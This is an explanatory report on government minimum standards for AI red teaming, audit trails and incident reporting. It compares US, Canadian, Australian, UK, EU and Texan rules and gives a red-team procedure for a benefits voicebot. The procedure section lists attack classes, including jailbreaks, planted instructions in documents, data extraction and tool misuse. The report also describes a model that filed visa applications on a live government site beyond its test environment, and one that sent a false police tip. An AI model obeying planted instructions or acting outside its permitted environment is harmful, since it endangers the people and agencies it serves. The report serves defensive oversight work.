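# Minimum standards for red teaming, audit trails and incident reporting in government AI systems

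## What are these standards, and why set them centrally?

A minimum standard for government AI is a requirement that a central body, usually a budget office, digital agency or cybersecurity agency, sets and every covered agency must meet. Three such standards deal with failure. They require agencies to try to break AI systems on purpose, keep records that let an outsider work out what a system did, and report when something goes wrong.

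US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The count excludes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security work. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, including a call-centre voicebot.

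### The terms

Suppose that a benefits office runs a voicebot of this sort, which answers callers' questions about their claims.

Red teaming is testing in which people or software deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Here, testers would ring the line and try to talk the bot into reading out a stranger's claim. Official definitions disagree about who has to do the testing. The glossary of NIST, the US technical standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws, often in collaboration with the developers. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for evaluation by a third party. A benefits office that attacked its own bot would meet only the first definition. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that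 a testing requirement without a common definition is wide open to interpretation. It also treats red teaming as a single phase of testing, so a system that passes still needs other tests.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system did and who acted on it. For the voicebot, it would show that the bot quoted an appeal deadline at 10.14, which model version produced the answer, and which clerk then closed the case. One definition in NIST's *audit trail* entry covers only who accessed a system and what that user did. That is too narrow for a bot, because much of what matters is what the bot itself did.

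A system is auditable if an independent reviewer can check claims about it from its records, documents and available access. An audit is the examination, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that auditability has to be part of how people develop and govern the system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets a strict test. The policy, the scope, the records (with who wrote them) and the rule for deciding must all be in place before the check begins, and the reviewer must be able to get the records. The claim "The voicebot is safe" fails this test, but "Between March and June the voicebot gave no claim details to a caller who had not passed the identity check" can meet it if the call logs exist and somebody has settled in advance what counts as passing.

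An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, fails in a way that matters, or operates outside its set limits, though legal definitions differ. For example, an incident occurs if a chatbot tells a veteran that he has ninety days to appeal when he has sixty, and he misses the deadline.

The toolchain is the software an agency uses to build, run, test and monitor its AI systems. The voicebot's toolchain might include a speech recogniser, a language model, a link to the claims database, a call recorder and a program that scores test calls. Another office may have bought all five from other suppliers.

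A simple minimum standard would require every office with a voicebot to test it with harmful requests before opening the line. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency sets its minimum by marking each criterion in its AI technical standard as required or recommended. *Statement 4* requires end-to-end auditability. *Statement 28* requires agencies to test how a system handles incorrect or harmful inputs, but only recommends red teaming. An Australian department could therefore meet the minimum without ever having testers attack its voicebot.

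### How AI differs from ordinary software

Governments have tested and logged software for decades, but AI needs rules of its own, partly because its outputs vary. Two callers can ask the voicebot the same question and get different answers, one of them wrong. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that an administrator can trace the logic behind an odd database result step by step, but that when an AI system suggests refusing someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

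Spring and Bawa think people exaggerate this difference. In 1986, ordinary software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, caused several deaths by running operations in the wrong order, a kind of fault that engineers often struggle to reproduce. In 2021, a flaw in the NGINX web server could let an attacker take control of the whole machine by changing a few bytes of input. The two officials conclude that evaluators should adapt existing software testing rather than reinvent it. That seems right about method, but their comparisons concern safety, reliability and randomness, and two other differences matter at least as much to an agency.

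The first is that the supplier can change the system after the agency has tested it. Suppliers also update ordinary cloud software, but an update to one function usually doesn't affect the others, whereas retraining a model may change any part of its behaviour. Much existing regulation assumes that systems are more stable than this. Brookings describes US security authorisations that rest on an assessment at one point in time, with another review after major changes. As a modest remedy, the Australian standard suggests logging the system version, who modified it, under what authority and why.

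The second is that some AI systems act. An AI agent carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) singles out this ability to act as the important break with earlier generative AI. A voicebot that only talks can mislead a caller, but one with write access to the claims database can also send the caller's money to the wrong account.

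Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which the AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Nobody had attacked the model or told it to do this. The system belonged to a developer, not an agency, but an agency's own AI agent could also encounter a web page that fails to load.

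### How testing, logging and reporting feed each other

The visa episode also shows why the three duties belong together. Someone who has read about it can write a new test that gives an agent a form that will not load and checks whether it looks for the real one. If it does, the agency knows to watch in service for submissions to any address outside an approved list, which it can do only if its logs record the address of every submission. If the behaviour still occurs in service, reporting it lets other agencies add the same test before they meet the same fault.

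NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out a cycle of preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The agencies advise organisations to red-team their controls before relying on them, define the signs of an incident in advance, and keep the evidence when one occurs. The practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

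If one duty is removed, the others lose much of their value. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after detection. Without records, investigators cannot explain a failure even if it is reported promptly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI governance think tank, therefore pairs wider reporting duties for AI developers with rules on which data they must preserve and on tracing an action to a particular agent.

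### Who can see what, and who can change it

Five parties are involved, and none sees the whole system. The central standard-setter mostly sees what agencies send it. In the United States, several bodies share the standard-setting role. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues guidance and reviews agencies' lists of AI uses, while NIST develops technical standards. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach as of July 2025.

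Agencies know their own callers and cases but often know little about the product. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic information, such as the data behind a system or the inputs it used. Suppliers know more, but a company that builds on someone else's model may be unable to disclose what it cannot inspect.

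| Party | Can usually see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Central standard-setter | What agencies report | The requirement, its deadline, the reporting form |
| Agency | Its own calls, cases and outcomes | Where it uses the system, which tools the system can reach, the contract, the off switch |
| Supplier | The product's design and tests, and faults at other customers | The product, its updates, what it can log |
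| Auditor | Whatever records the agency kept or can obtain | Nothing directly; it makes findings and recommendations |
| Affected person | One call, one letter, one decision | Their own case, where a complaint or appeal route exists |

The auditor depends most on what others did earlier. The UK National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, developed with its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands, sets out for public bodies in advance what an auditor will look for, from evaluation before launch to monitoring in live use. If nobody recorded the voicebot's calls in March, no auditor can recover them in September. The caller is in an even worse position, because she may know that the answer was wrong but not whether a thousand other people heard it too.

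### The case for central rules

Many agencies buy the same AI products. Government Executive found 102 federal uses running on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude. These counts are limited evidence, since 102 is under 3% of the inventory. More broadly, Brookings found that contractors built or helped build the system in 72% of fully deployed uses for which agencies said who built it. If each agency tests a shared product alone, the government pays for much of the same work repeatedly, and other agencies may not hear about a fault that one of them finds. Suppliers also have more reason to meet one requirement from a whole government than a different requirement from each small customer.

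People who can test AI are scarce. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Listings are a rough proxy, and not everyone with AI expertise can red-team a system, so the number of capable testers is probably even smaller than this suggests. Eleven small agencies reported 60 AI uses between them, so it would make little sense for each to keep a red team for five or six systems.

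Central rules should also make evidence comparable and protection more equal. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis. The label determines whether an agency must account for its testing, monitoring and appeal process, so a person's safeguards can depend on which office handles their case. Both offices were already working under one central definition, so a common rule will not ensure equal treatment if each office interprets its key term for itself.

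### The case against

Agencies use AI for different work. Brookings reports that 54% of the Justice Department's AI uses support law enforcement, while 45% of those at Veterans Affairs support health and medical services. A list of red-team attacks suited to a chatbot that explains forms would miss most of what could go wrong when AI summarises a patient's record. A list long enough to cover both would make each agency spend scarce time on tests irrelevant to its work.

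Capacity is just as uneven. Large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses, while small ones reported five. Any requirement with a fixed cost, such as setting up a reporting office, is therefore a much heavier burden for small agencies. Scarcity can thus be an argument for or against central standards, depending on the support that comes with them. A small agency benefits if it also receives shared tests and people to run them, but if it receives only the duty, it will probably just fill in a form.

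The objection with the most evidence is that paperwork takes the place of testing. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 fact sheets that AI suppliers had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments unconnected with the think tank. The form has 23 questions, including one on performance. Twenty-one suppliers gave no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Twenty-two disclosed almost nothing about training data. In its own review, the coalition mainly checked whether the form was complete.

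Those fact sheets were voluntary and mostly public, and some suppliers treated them as advertising. A binding duty might therefore do better, though the federal record offers only limited reassurance. OMB requires risk information for high-impact uses, yet Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of it. Vague terms also make evasion easier. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that an "audit" in law or policy can mean anything from a rigorous independent review to a self-assessment. Kuehnert and colleagues would keep the documents as a way to start a conversation with the supplier, and add hands-on or third-party evaluation. For a central minimum, that means asking the benefits office for the test calls and their results, because almost any test would justify a signed statement that testing took place.

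## What do governments require of their agencies now?

US civilian agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it and monitor it afterwards. The central rule, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), does not require them to red-team this AI, keep an audit trail of what it does, or report AI incidents. The memorandum, known as M-25-21, is dated 3 April and covers executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, whether they build their AI, buy it or have a contractor run it.

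### Which uses count as high-impact

The testing and monitoring duties apply only to high-impact uses. To qualify, the AI's output must be a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
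- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on whether AI is a "principal basis" for the decision, a term OMB does not define. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a human sign-off does not exempt it. But if AI contributes to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it, the duties do not apply. The two immigration agencies that labelled similar uses differently disagreed over whether AI was a principal basis.

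To narrow the room for argument, OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for what the agency does. They fall roughly into these groups:

- Physical danger: safety functions in infrastructure and emergency services, robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people, weapons and active defence, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed.
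- Health care: diagnosis, treatment, medical devices, and the allocation of care under public insurance.
- Policing, borders and security: identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals, picking faces out of a crowd, controlling entry to government buildings, and enforcing sanctions and trade controls.
- Dealings with the state: applications for benefits and loans, continued eligibility, fraud detection, penalties, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.
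- Speech and work: removing or limiting protected speech, and hiring, promoting, disciplining or dismissing federal employees.

Whether the benefits office's voicebot is high-impact depends on what it does. A bot that only gives out opening hours is not. If it recognises callers by their voices before opening their claims, it controls access to a benefits service, a use that is on the list. A bot that quotes appeal deadlines is harder to classify. A wrong answer could cause a veteran to lose his appeal, but the answer is not itself an agency decision, so an official could argue either way.

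An agency can rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-impact. An official who thinks the use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, the senior official each agency must name to oversee its AI. The agency must then publish a summary of the determination and its justification, so far as the law allows. OMB's guidance is inconsistent about whether agencies must report these determinations to OMB. In the main text, chief AI officers provide them on request, but the table of actions at the end has agencies report them directly.

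### The seven practices

For every high-impact use, an agency must do the following:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it must test in another way, for instance by sending the service questions and observing the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment. This covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development must comment on it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
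3. Monitor the system in service, through testing and periodic human review, for damage to its performance or security and for changes in the system, its data or its setting.
4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output and manage its risks.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
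7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

Agencies must carry out the first practice, pre-deployment testing, even when they lack access to a supplier's model. But OMB sets no method, number of tests or pass mark, and it does not require anyone to attack the system. The memorandum lists deliberate manipulation of AI among the things that can create risk, but OMB requires no test for it. A benefits office could put 200 ordinary questions to its voicebot, record the answers and reasonably say that it had tested before deployment, even if it never tried to make the voicebot reveal a stranger's claim.

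Records get even less attention. Under the monitoring practice, agencies must develop processes for traceability "where possible". The memorandum explains traceability only in a separate passage on agency strategies, as the ability to track and audit datasets. An agency can therefore keep full records of its data and paperwork without recording what the voicebot tells callers.

Agencies must be ready to show OMB that they have implemented the practices, whether in periodic reviews, in the annual list of AI uses or on direct request. These checks cover procedures rather than failures. If the voicebot quotes the wrong deadline to a thousand callers, the agency must deal with the fault, but M-25-21 does not require it to tell OMB or another agency that uses the same product.

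Existing federal rules fill part of the gap, because the memorandum leaves in place agencies' duties on cybersecurity incidents and breaches of personal information. Under these rules, an agency may well have to report a bot that discloses one person's claim to another, but probably not one that confidently misstates the law, though that error could do more damage.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

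Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the seven practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue the AI. OMB's rules apply only to the part of a system that relies on AI, so a benefits office would have to switch off the bot but could keep the telephone line. Agencies also need a plan for suspending high-impact AI that performs poorly, and must stop using it altogether if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

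This sanction is weaker in practice than on paper, because the agency that wants the system also decides whether it complies and has two lawful ways to keep using it without all seven practices.

One exemption in OMB's memorandum covers pilots of limited scale and duration. The practices do not bind such a pilot if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks the certification centrally. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part, a choice the memorandum does not give them once the system is in full use. OMB gives no figure for "limited", so an agency could claim the exemption for a six-month trial in one call centre or a two-year trial in ten.

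The other is the waiver. A chief AI officer may waive one or more of the requirements for a specific application after a written assessment of that system in its setting. The officer may do so only if compliance would, on balance, leave people's safety or rights worse protected, or would hold up the agency's critical work to an unacceptable degree. After a hurricane, for example, an emergency agency might argue that full testing of a translation tool would leave people without help for weeks. A shortage of testers does not in itself justify a waiver, though an agency could try to present it as an impediment.

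Agencies must disclose more about waivers than about pilots. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision to grant a waiver, must certify each waiver again every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days with the supporting evidence. The agency must also publish a summary. OMB asks for no equivalent report or publication for pilots. An agency would therefore attract less attention by calling its system a pilot, or by deciding that the output is not a principal basis for any decision or action, than by applying for a waiver, the exception designed for hard cases.

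### What the rules used to be

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) described M-24-10 as the first binding government-wide requirements for agencies' use of AI.

The older memorandum used two labels, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", where the current one uses a single label. Nine practices applied to both kinds of AI, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless OMB gave them an extension of up to a year or their own chief AI officer granted a waiver. The deadline had passed only four months before the new memorandum gave agencies another year, so there was little time to judge whether the older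 rules worked.

OMB's testing requirements were more extensive in 2024. Agencies had to test AI in conditions as close as possible to real use, then test again at least once a year and after any significant modification. They could not use the AI unless the results showed that it would achieve its benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced its risks. OMB also told agencies to monitor and defend systems against attacks specific to AI, and referred them to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of such attacks.

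The current text keeps some of this. Agencies must still watch for changes after deployment and state in their impact assessments how they will reassess a system after a significant modification. But the text replaces the yearly minimum with "periodic" review. This matters most for purchased systems, which may change several times between reviews.

Protections for people affected by AI weakened more. Under M-24-10, agencies had to notify individuals when rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them, and offer a human alternative where practicable. The current seven practices include neither duty, although the right to human review remains in a weaker form. People who don't know that AI contributed to a refusal are less likely to complain about it, and complaints are one way an agency learns that something is wrong.

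The 2024 rule did not require red teaming either. OMB only encouraged agencies to ask for red-team results in contracts for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The rule also did not require agencies to report incidents, though it asked an interagency council to share lessons about responding to AI incidents that might have harmed someone. The 2025 rewrite weakened testing and notice, but even before it, agencies had no general duty to red-team systems or report their failures.

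OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), a memorandum about purchasing, came closer to all three standards than any other US civilian policy. It required agencies, to the greatest extent practicable, to write contracts under which suppliers would disclose serious AI incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours, or in a timely manner according to severity. The time was counted from when the supplier reasonably believed that the incident had occurred. Each agency decided what "serious" meant, so two agencies with the same supplier could receive different reports about the same fault.

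The same memorandum required contracts for AI that affected rights or safety to give agencies enough access and time to test it in real conditions, or agencies could require detailed results from the supplier instead. Contracts could not prohibit agencies from disclosing how they tested or what they found. As far as practicable, suppliers were not to see the data used for independent evaluations, since a supplier that has seen the test data can train its system to do well on it.

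For systems that identify people by face, fingerprint or gait, OMB told agencies to seek contract terms on detailed logs of the inputs, outputs, system settings, and candidate matches with their scores and order. With such a log, a reviewer could see whether an officer had picked the top match or a lower-ranked one. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the memorandum's additional practices for generative AI include red teaming and sharing the results.

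These provisions still fell well short of a common minimum. They applied only to AI that agencies bought, and the logging terms covered only one kind of system. Incident reports went from the supplier to the agency, which had no duty to pass them to a central body. GAO records that OMB replaced M-24-18 with new purchasing guidance, M-25-22, in April 2025.

The shorter list is defensible. OMB says that risk policies should contain the minimum number of requirements necessary and that agencies must be able to understand and implement them. Seven practices would protect people better than fifteen if agencies followed only the shorter list. But the cuts removed a yearly test as well as paperwork. The test produces evidence about the system itself, which is the most important thing for a minimum standard to require, so it is an odd requirement to drop.

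### National security systems

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, which federal law broadly defines as a system that is involved in intelligence, military command or weapons, or that handles classified information. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact practices even for their other systems, though OMB encourages them to follow the practices. The Pentagon has no such general exemption, so an AI tool that screens applicants for its civilian jobs can be high-impact. But the Pentagon does not have to list its individual AI uses, so outsiders are less likely to notice if a required test is missing.

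Since June 2026, the main presidential instruction for the exempt systems has been the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25. The new memorandum tells defence and intelligence bodies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with "rigorous" testing and security measures.

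Later documents were to supply most of the detail. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for national security systems, and the director of OMB had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems. The policy was to include reporting requirements and match the civilian rules as far as appropriate. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. Officials would review the methods and then publish them "where appropriate", so some may never be made public. A classified annex was also due.

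A week later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of the same systems. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the president re-established the committee and made the director of the NSA the national manager for these systems. The two orders give this sector a technical agency with a lead role in both testing methods and security, which the civilian side lacks.

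The White House requires national security bodies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the risk that a supplier will change a system after the agency has tested it. On this point the White House went further than OMB, whose memo M-25-21 requires agencies to look out for such changes but gives them no general right to approve them first.

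The published text contains little about failures. It mentions red teaming only as a possible part of joint work with AI companies. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, remedying and recovering from degraded performance or lost or leaked data, whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. The published sections never use the term outside this definition. The definition also fits AI agents poorly. The Anthropic model that filed visa applications on the live State Department site was working in the wrong place, but its performance had not obviously degraded and it had lost no data.

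The privacy group EPIC regards the memorandum's safeguards as mostly rhetorical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the drafters of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy law. This criticism is too harsh on the testing provisions, which name responsible officials and set dates, but fairer on civil liberties, where the memorandum largely restates that existing law applies.

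### How other governments compare

The Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, whatever technology they use. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. These range from level I, where the effects are slight and easily reversed, to level IV, where they are very serious and may be permanent. Duties increase with the level. Outside experts or other qualified reviewers must examine systems at level II and above, and a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. This avoids the sharp threshold in the American rules, which apply either all seven practices to a use or none. The drawback is that the result depends on how candidly a department answers questions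 about its own project.

Australia's technical standard only recommends red teaming. It also expects agencies to have a process for resolving incidents. This duty covers handling failures within the agency, but not reporting them to others.

In the UK, most of these standards are advisory. The government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, offers departments principles and guidance on testing, security and monitoring. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard goes further and requires central departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. A voicebot that takes calls from the public would need a record even if it made no decisions. People can learn from the record that the bot exists and how the department uses it, but the department can publish it without having red-teamed the bot.

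The European Union has the most extensive set of binding duties, because its AI Act is a law that binds both public bodies and suppliers. The Act lists uses it treats as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The supplier must test such a system and build it to record events automatically. The public body must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, monitor it in use, keep the logs it controls and report serious incidents. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing from the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, but not from the agencies that use them. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

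The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits decisions, so the dates in the 2024 text may no longer be correct.

Texas has taken a similar approach to OMB's through legislation. Senate Bill 1964, passed in 2025, directs the state's technology department to set minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems, those that make, or are a controlling factor in, consequential decisions. "Controlling factor" sounds like a higher bar than the federal "principal basis", so a system that only advises an official may be more likely to fall outside the Texas rule than the federal one.

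In the table, "absent" means that the AI rule itself contains no such duty. General laws on cybersecurity, privacy and public records may still require a log or a report.

| Government | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Testing | Logs | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, civilian (M-25-21) | Executive agencies; intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven practices | High-impact use | Binding; red teaming absent | Absent, beyond traceability "where possible" | Absent |
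| US, national security (NSPM-11) | Defence, intelligence and other national security bodies | AI in national security work | Binding in general terms; red teaming optional | Absent from the public text | Absent from the public text |
| Canada | Federal departments | System that makes or supports an administrative decision | Binding; red teaming absent | Binding for traceability of data | Absent |
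| Australia | Commonwealth agencies, with defence and intelligence carve-outs | AI system in an agency | Binding; red teaming advised | Binding | Binding only as an internal process |
| UK | Central departments and some other public bodies | For the public record: influence on decisions, or direct contact with the public | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| EU | Public bodies and their suppliers | Listed high-risk use | Binding, mainly on the supplier | Binding | Binding |
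| Texas | State agencies | "Heightened scrutiny" system | Binding assessment of risks and performance | Left to state standards | Left to state standards |

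## What should a minimum red-team test include?

A minimum red-team test should attack the whole system as the agency plans to run it, with its real tools and permissions. It should end with a named official accepting whatever risk remains after the fixes. OMB requires US agencies to test high-impact AI but gives them no procedure for attacking it. J-AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, has published a detailed 15-step procedure as a voluntary guide. It is written mainly for companies that build or supply systems containing large language models, but J-AISI suggests that buyers can use it too.

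### The test, step by step

The nine steps below condense J-AISI's procedure, apply it to the benefits office's voicebot and add a sign-off.

1. Describe the system and its permissions. The testers need a diagram of everything that feeds the language model and everything that acts on its output. For the voicebot, the most important detail is whether it can only read the claims database or can also change it.
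2. Name the likely attackers and harms. A fraudster may want a stranger's bank details, and a violent former partner may want an address. J-AISI advises testers to work this out with the system's managers and with experts in the field, who here would be claims officers and benefits lawyers.
3. Choose the attack classes and define success before anyone starts. "The bot gives any detail of a claim to a caller who has not passed the identity check" is a usable definition, while "the bot behaves unsafely" is not.
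4. Set a budget of people, days and attempts. An attack that fails once may work later, so the plan should fix how many times to repeat each one. It should also settle whether to attack the live service, which may disrupt it, or a copy, which may behave differently.
5. Run the attacks. J-AISI suggests starting with an automated tool that tries a library of known attacks on the model. Testers then adapt the successful ones to this system and try them on the whole of it, to see whether a bad output does any damage. People must check the tool's results, because it will count many failures as successes.
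6. Record every attempt, including those that fail, with the exact input, output and settings.
7. Rate each finding by how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. The testers should report an urgent flaw at once, without waiting for the final report.
8. Fix the flaws and replay the recorded attacks. Filters on what goes into and comes out of the model help, but J-AISI warns that they cannot reliably stop every attack.
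9. Have a named official accept what remains. M-25-21 already requires an official to sign the impact assessment for high-impact AI, so an agency could simply attach the test results to it.

The supplier's tests of the underlying model don't replace most of these tests, because a model that reliably refuses to help with crime can still be used in a voicebot that reads out claims without checking who is calling. J-AISI therefore insists on testing the AI system as a whole, even when an outside company runs a well-tested model.

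### Which attacks to cover

A minimum should cover six classes of attack:

- Bypassing refusals, often called jailbreaking. The attacker rewords, encodes or disguises a forbidden request until the system complies.
- Hidden instructions. The attacker plants commands in a document or web page that the system will read. A claimant could hide a line in a medical letter telling an AI summariser to recommend approval.
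- Data leakage. The attacker extracts other people's records, confidential files or the system's own hidden instructions. The instructions may be harmless in themselves but help an attacker plan something worse.
- Misuse of connected tools. The attacker persuades the system to use a legitimate tool for the wrong purpose. In an exercise that Singapore's digital agency describes in IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), a tester told a simulated vending machine that a promotion had cut prices by 90%. It sold a drink that the tester's balance would not otherwise have covered.
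- Poisoned data. The attacker corrupts the material from which a system learns or looks up answers. Red teaming is poor at finding poisoned training data, as J-AISI acknowledges, so agencies also need to check their data sources and monitor the system in service.
- Inputs crafted to fool classifiers, which are systems that sort or identify things. Slight changes to a picture can make a system misread a road sign. If the voicebot recognises callers by voice, testers should try altered and synthetic recordings.

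Not every class of attack applies to every system. A voicebot that never reads outside documents, for example, cannot be attacked through instructions hidden in them. For each class, the agency should either run the test or record why the attack is impossible, so that a reviewer can check the reason.

### Failures that need no attacker

Many harmful failures occur when an honest person asks an ordinary question. The record of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using the UK government's published guidance, suggests that these failures can be more common than successful attacks.

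The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds the assistant. Its report *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the first red team, in which colleagues from across government tried to break an early version. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) discloses that internal testing led to jailbreaks. The team strengthened its filters before a larger pilot.

More than 10,000 people then asked about 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team counted 508 jailbreak attempts and reports that the filters stopped them all. But the latest accuracy score was 90%, up from 76% at first, so about one answer in ten fell short even without an attack. This is partly because the assessors applied the standards of published government guidance, and many of the failing answers were incomplete rather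 than false. An incomplete answer about a deadline can still cause somebody to lose a benefit, and a test consisting only of attacks would not cover such answers.

How people phrase questions matters too. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested language models on questions about UK public services. When it gave the models examples to follow, a common technique among chatbot users, the answers became shorter and less accurate.

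For the voicebot, claims officers should write questions with known answers, focusing on deadlines, eligibility and amounts. Some questions should imitate callers who are confused or mistaken about the rules. Tests of an AI agent should also include missing records and broken pages, like the form in the visa episode.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the GOV.UK team combines automated scoring, expert review of conversations, red teaming and live monitoring that flags problems for people to check. An agency with one voicebot could use all four methods on a much smaller scale.

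### What different levels of access allow

How much testers can learn depends on what they can see of the system.

| Access | What testers can do | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Try to bypass refusals, extract data, misuse tools and obtain wrong advice | Why an attack worked, or whether the model or a filter stopped it |
| Queries, logs and configuration | Also check permissions, see which tools the system used and aim attacks at particular filters | What is inside the supplier's model |
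| Full model access | Also design attacks using the model's internal workings, and test it with the filters removed | Whether an attack would succeed in service, unless they also test the whole system |

Query access is enough to find serious faults. In spring 2026, GAO investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards of all four widely used chatbots they tested. But query access provides weaker evidence when an attack fails, because the testers cannot see how close they came to succeeding. Suppliers' terms may also limit the number of queries.

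Government specialists sometimes get far more access. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute models without guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and access to its internal monitoring models. A benefits office is unlikely to get any of that from a voicebot supplier. But it can usually obtain the settings and logs for the parts it runs itself, including the database permissions, and a minimum standard should require testers to use them. Access to the rest of the system depends largely on the contract.

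### Who should do the testing

J-AISI requires whoever plans and runs the attacks to be independent of the managers responsible for the system. An agency can use its own staff, provided they do not work on the project. Spring and Bawa's definition is stricter because it treats red teaming as third-party evaluation.

The developer knows the system best and can fix faults fastest, but has an interest in a good result. A separate team in the agency knows its cases and callers, though it may share a boss with the project's managers. A central team is more independent and can use what it learns at one agency when testing another, but small agencies may have to wait for it. Outside firms can supply scarce skills, but they charge for them, and the agency must trust them with confidential information. CSET's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* recommends using third-party auditors to make up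 for a shortage of government staff, matching the amount of checking to the risk, and leaving final approval to officials.

Members of the public may notice failures that specialists miss. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) favours their participation partly because it brings a community's own concerns into the test. An agency testing the voicebot could invite veterans and their carers to try it with invented claims, alongside trained attackers, who are more likely to find a flaw in the database connection.

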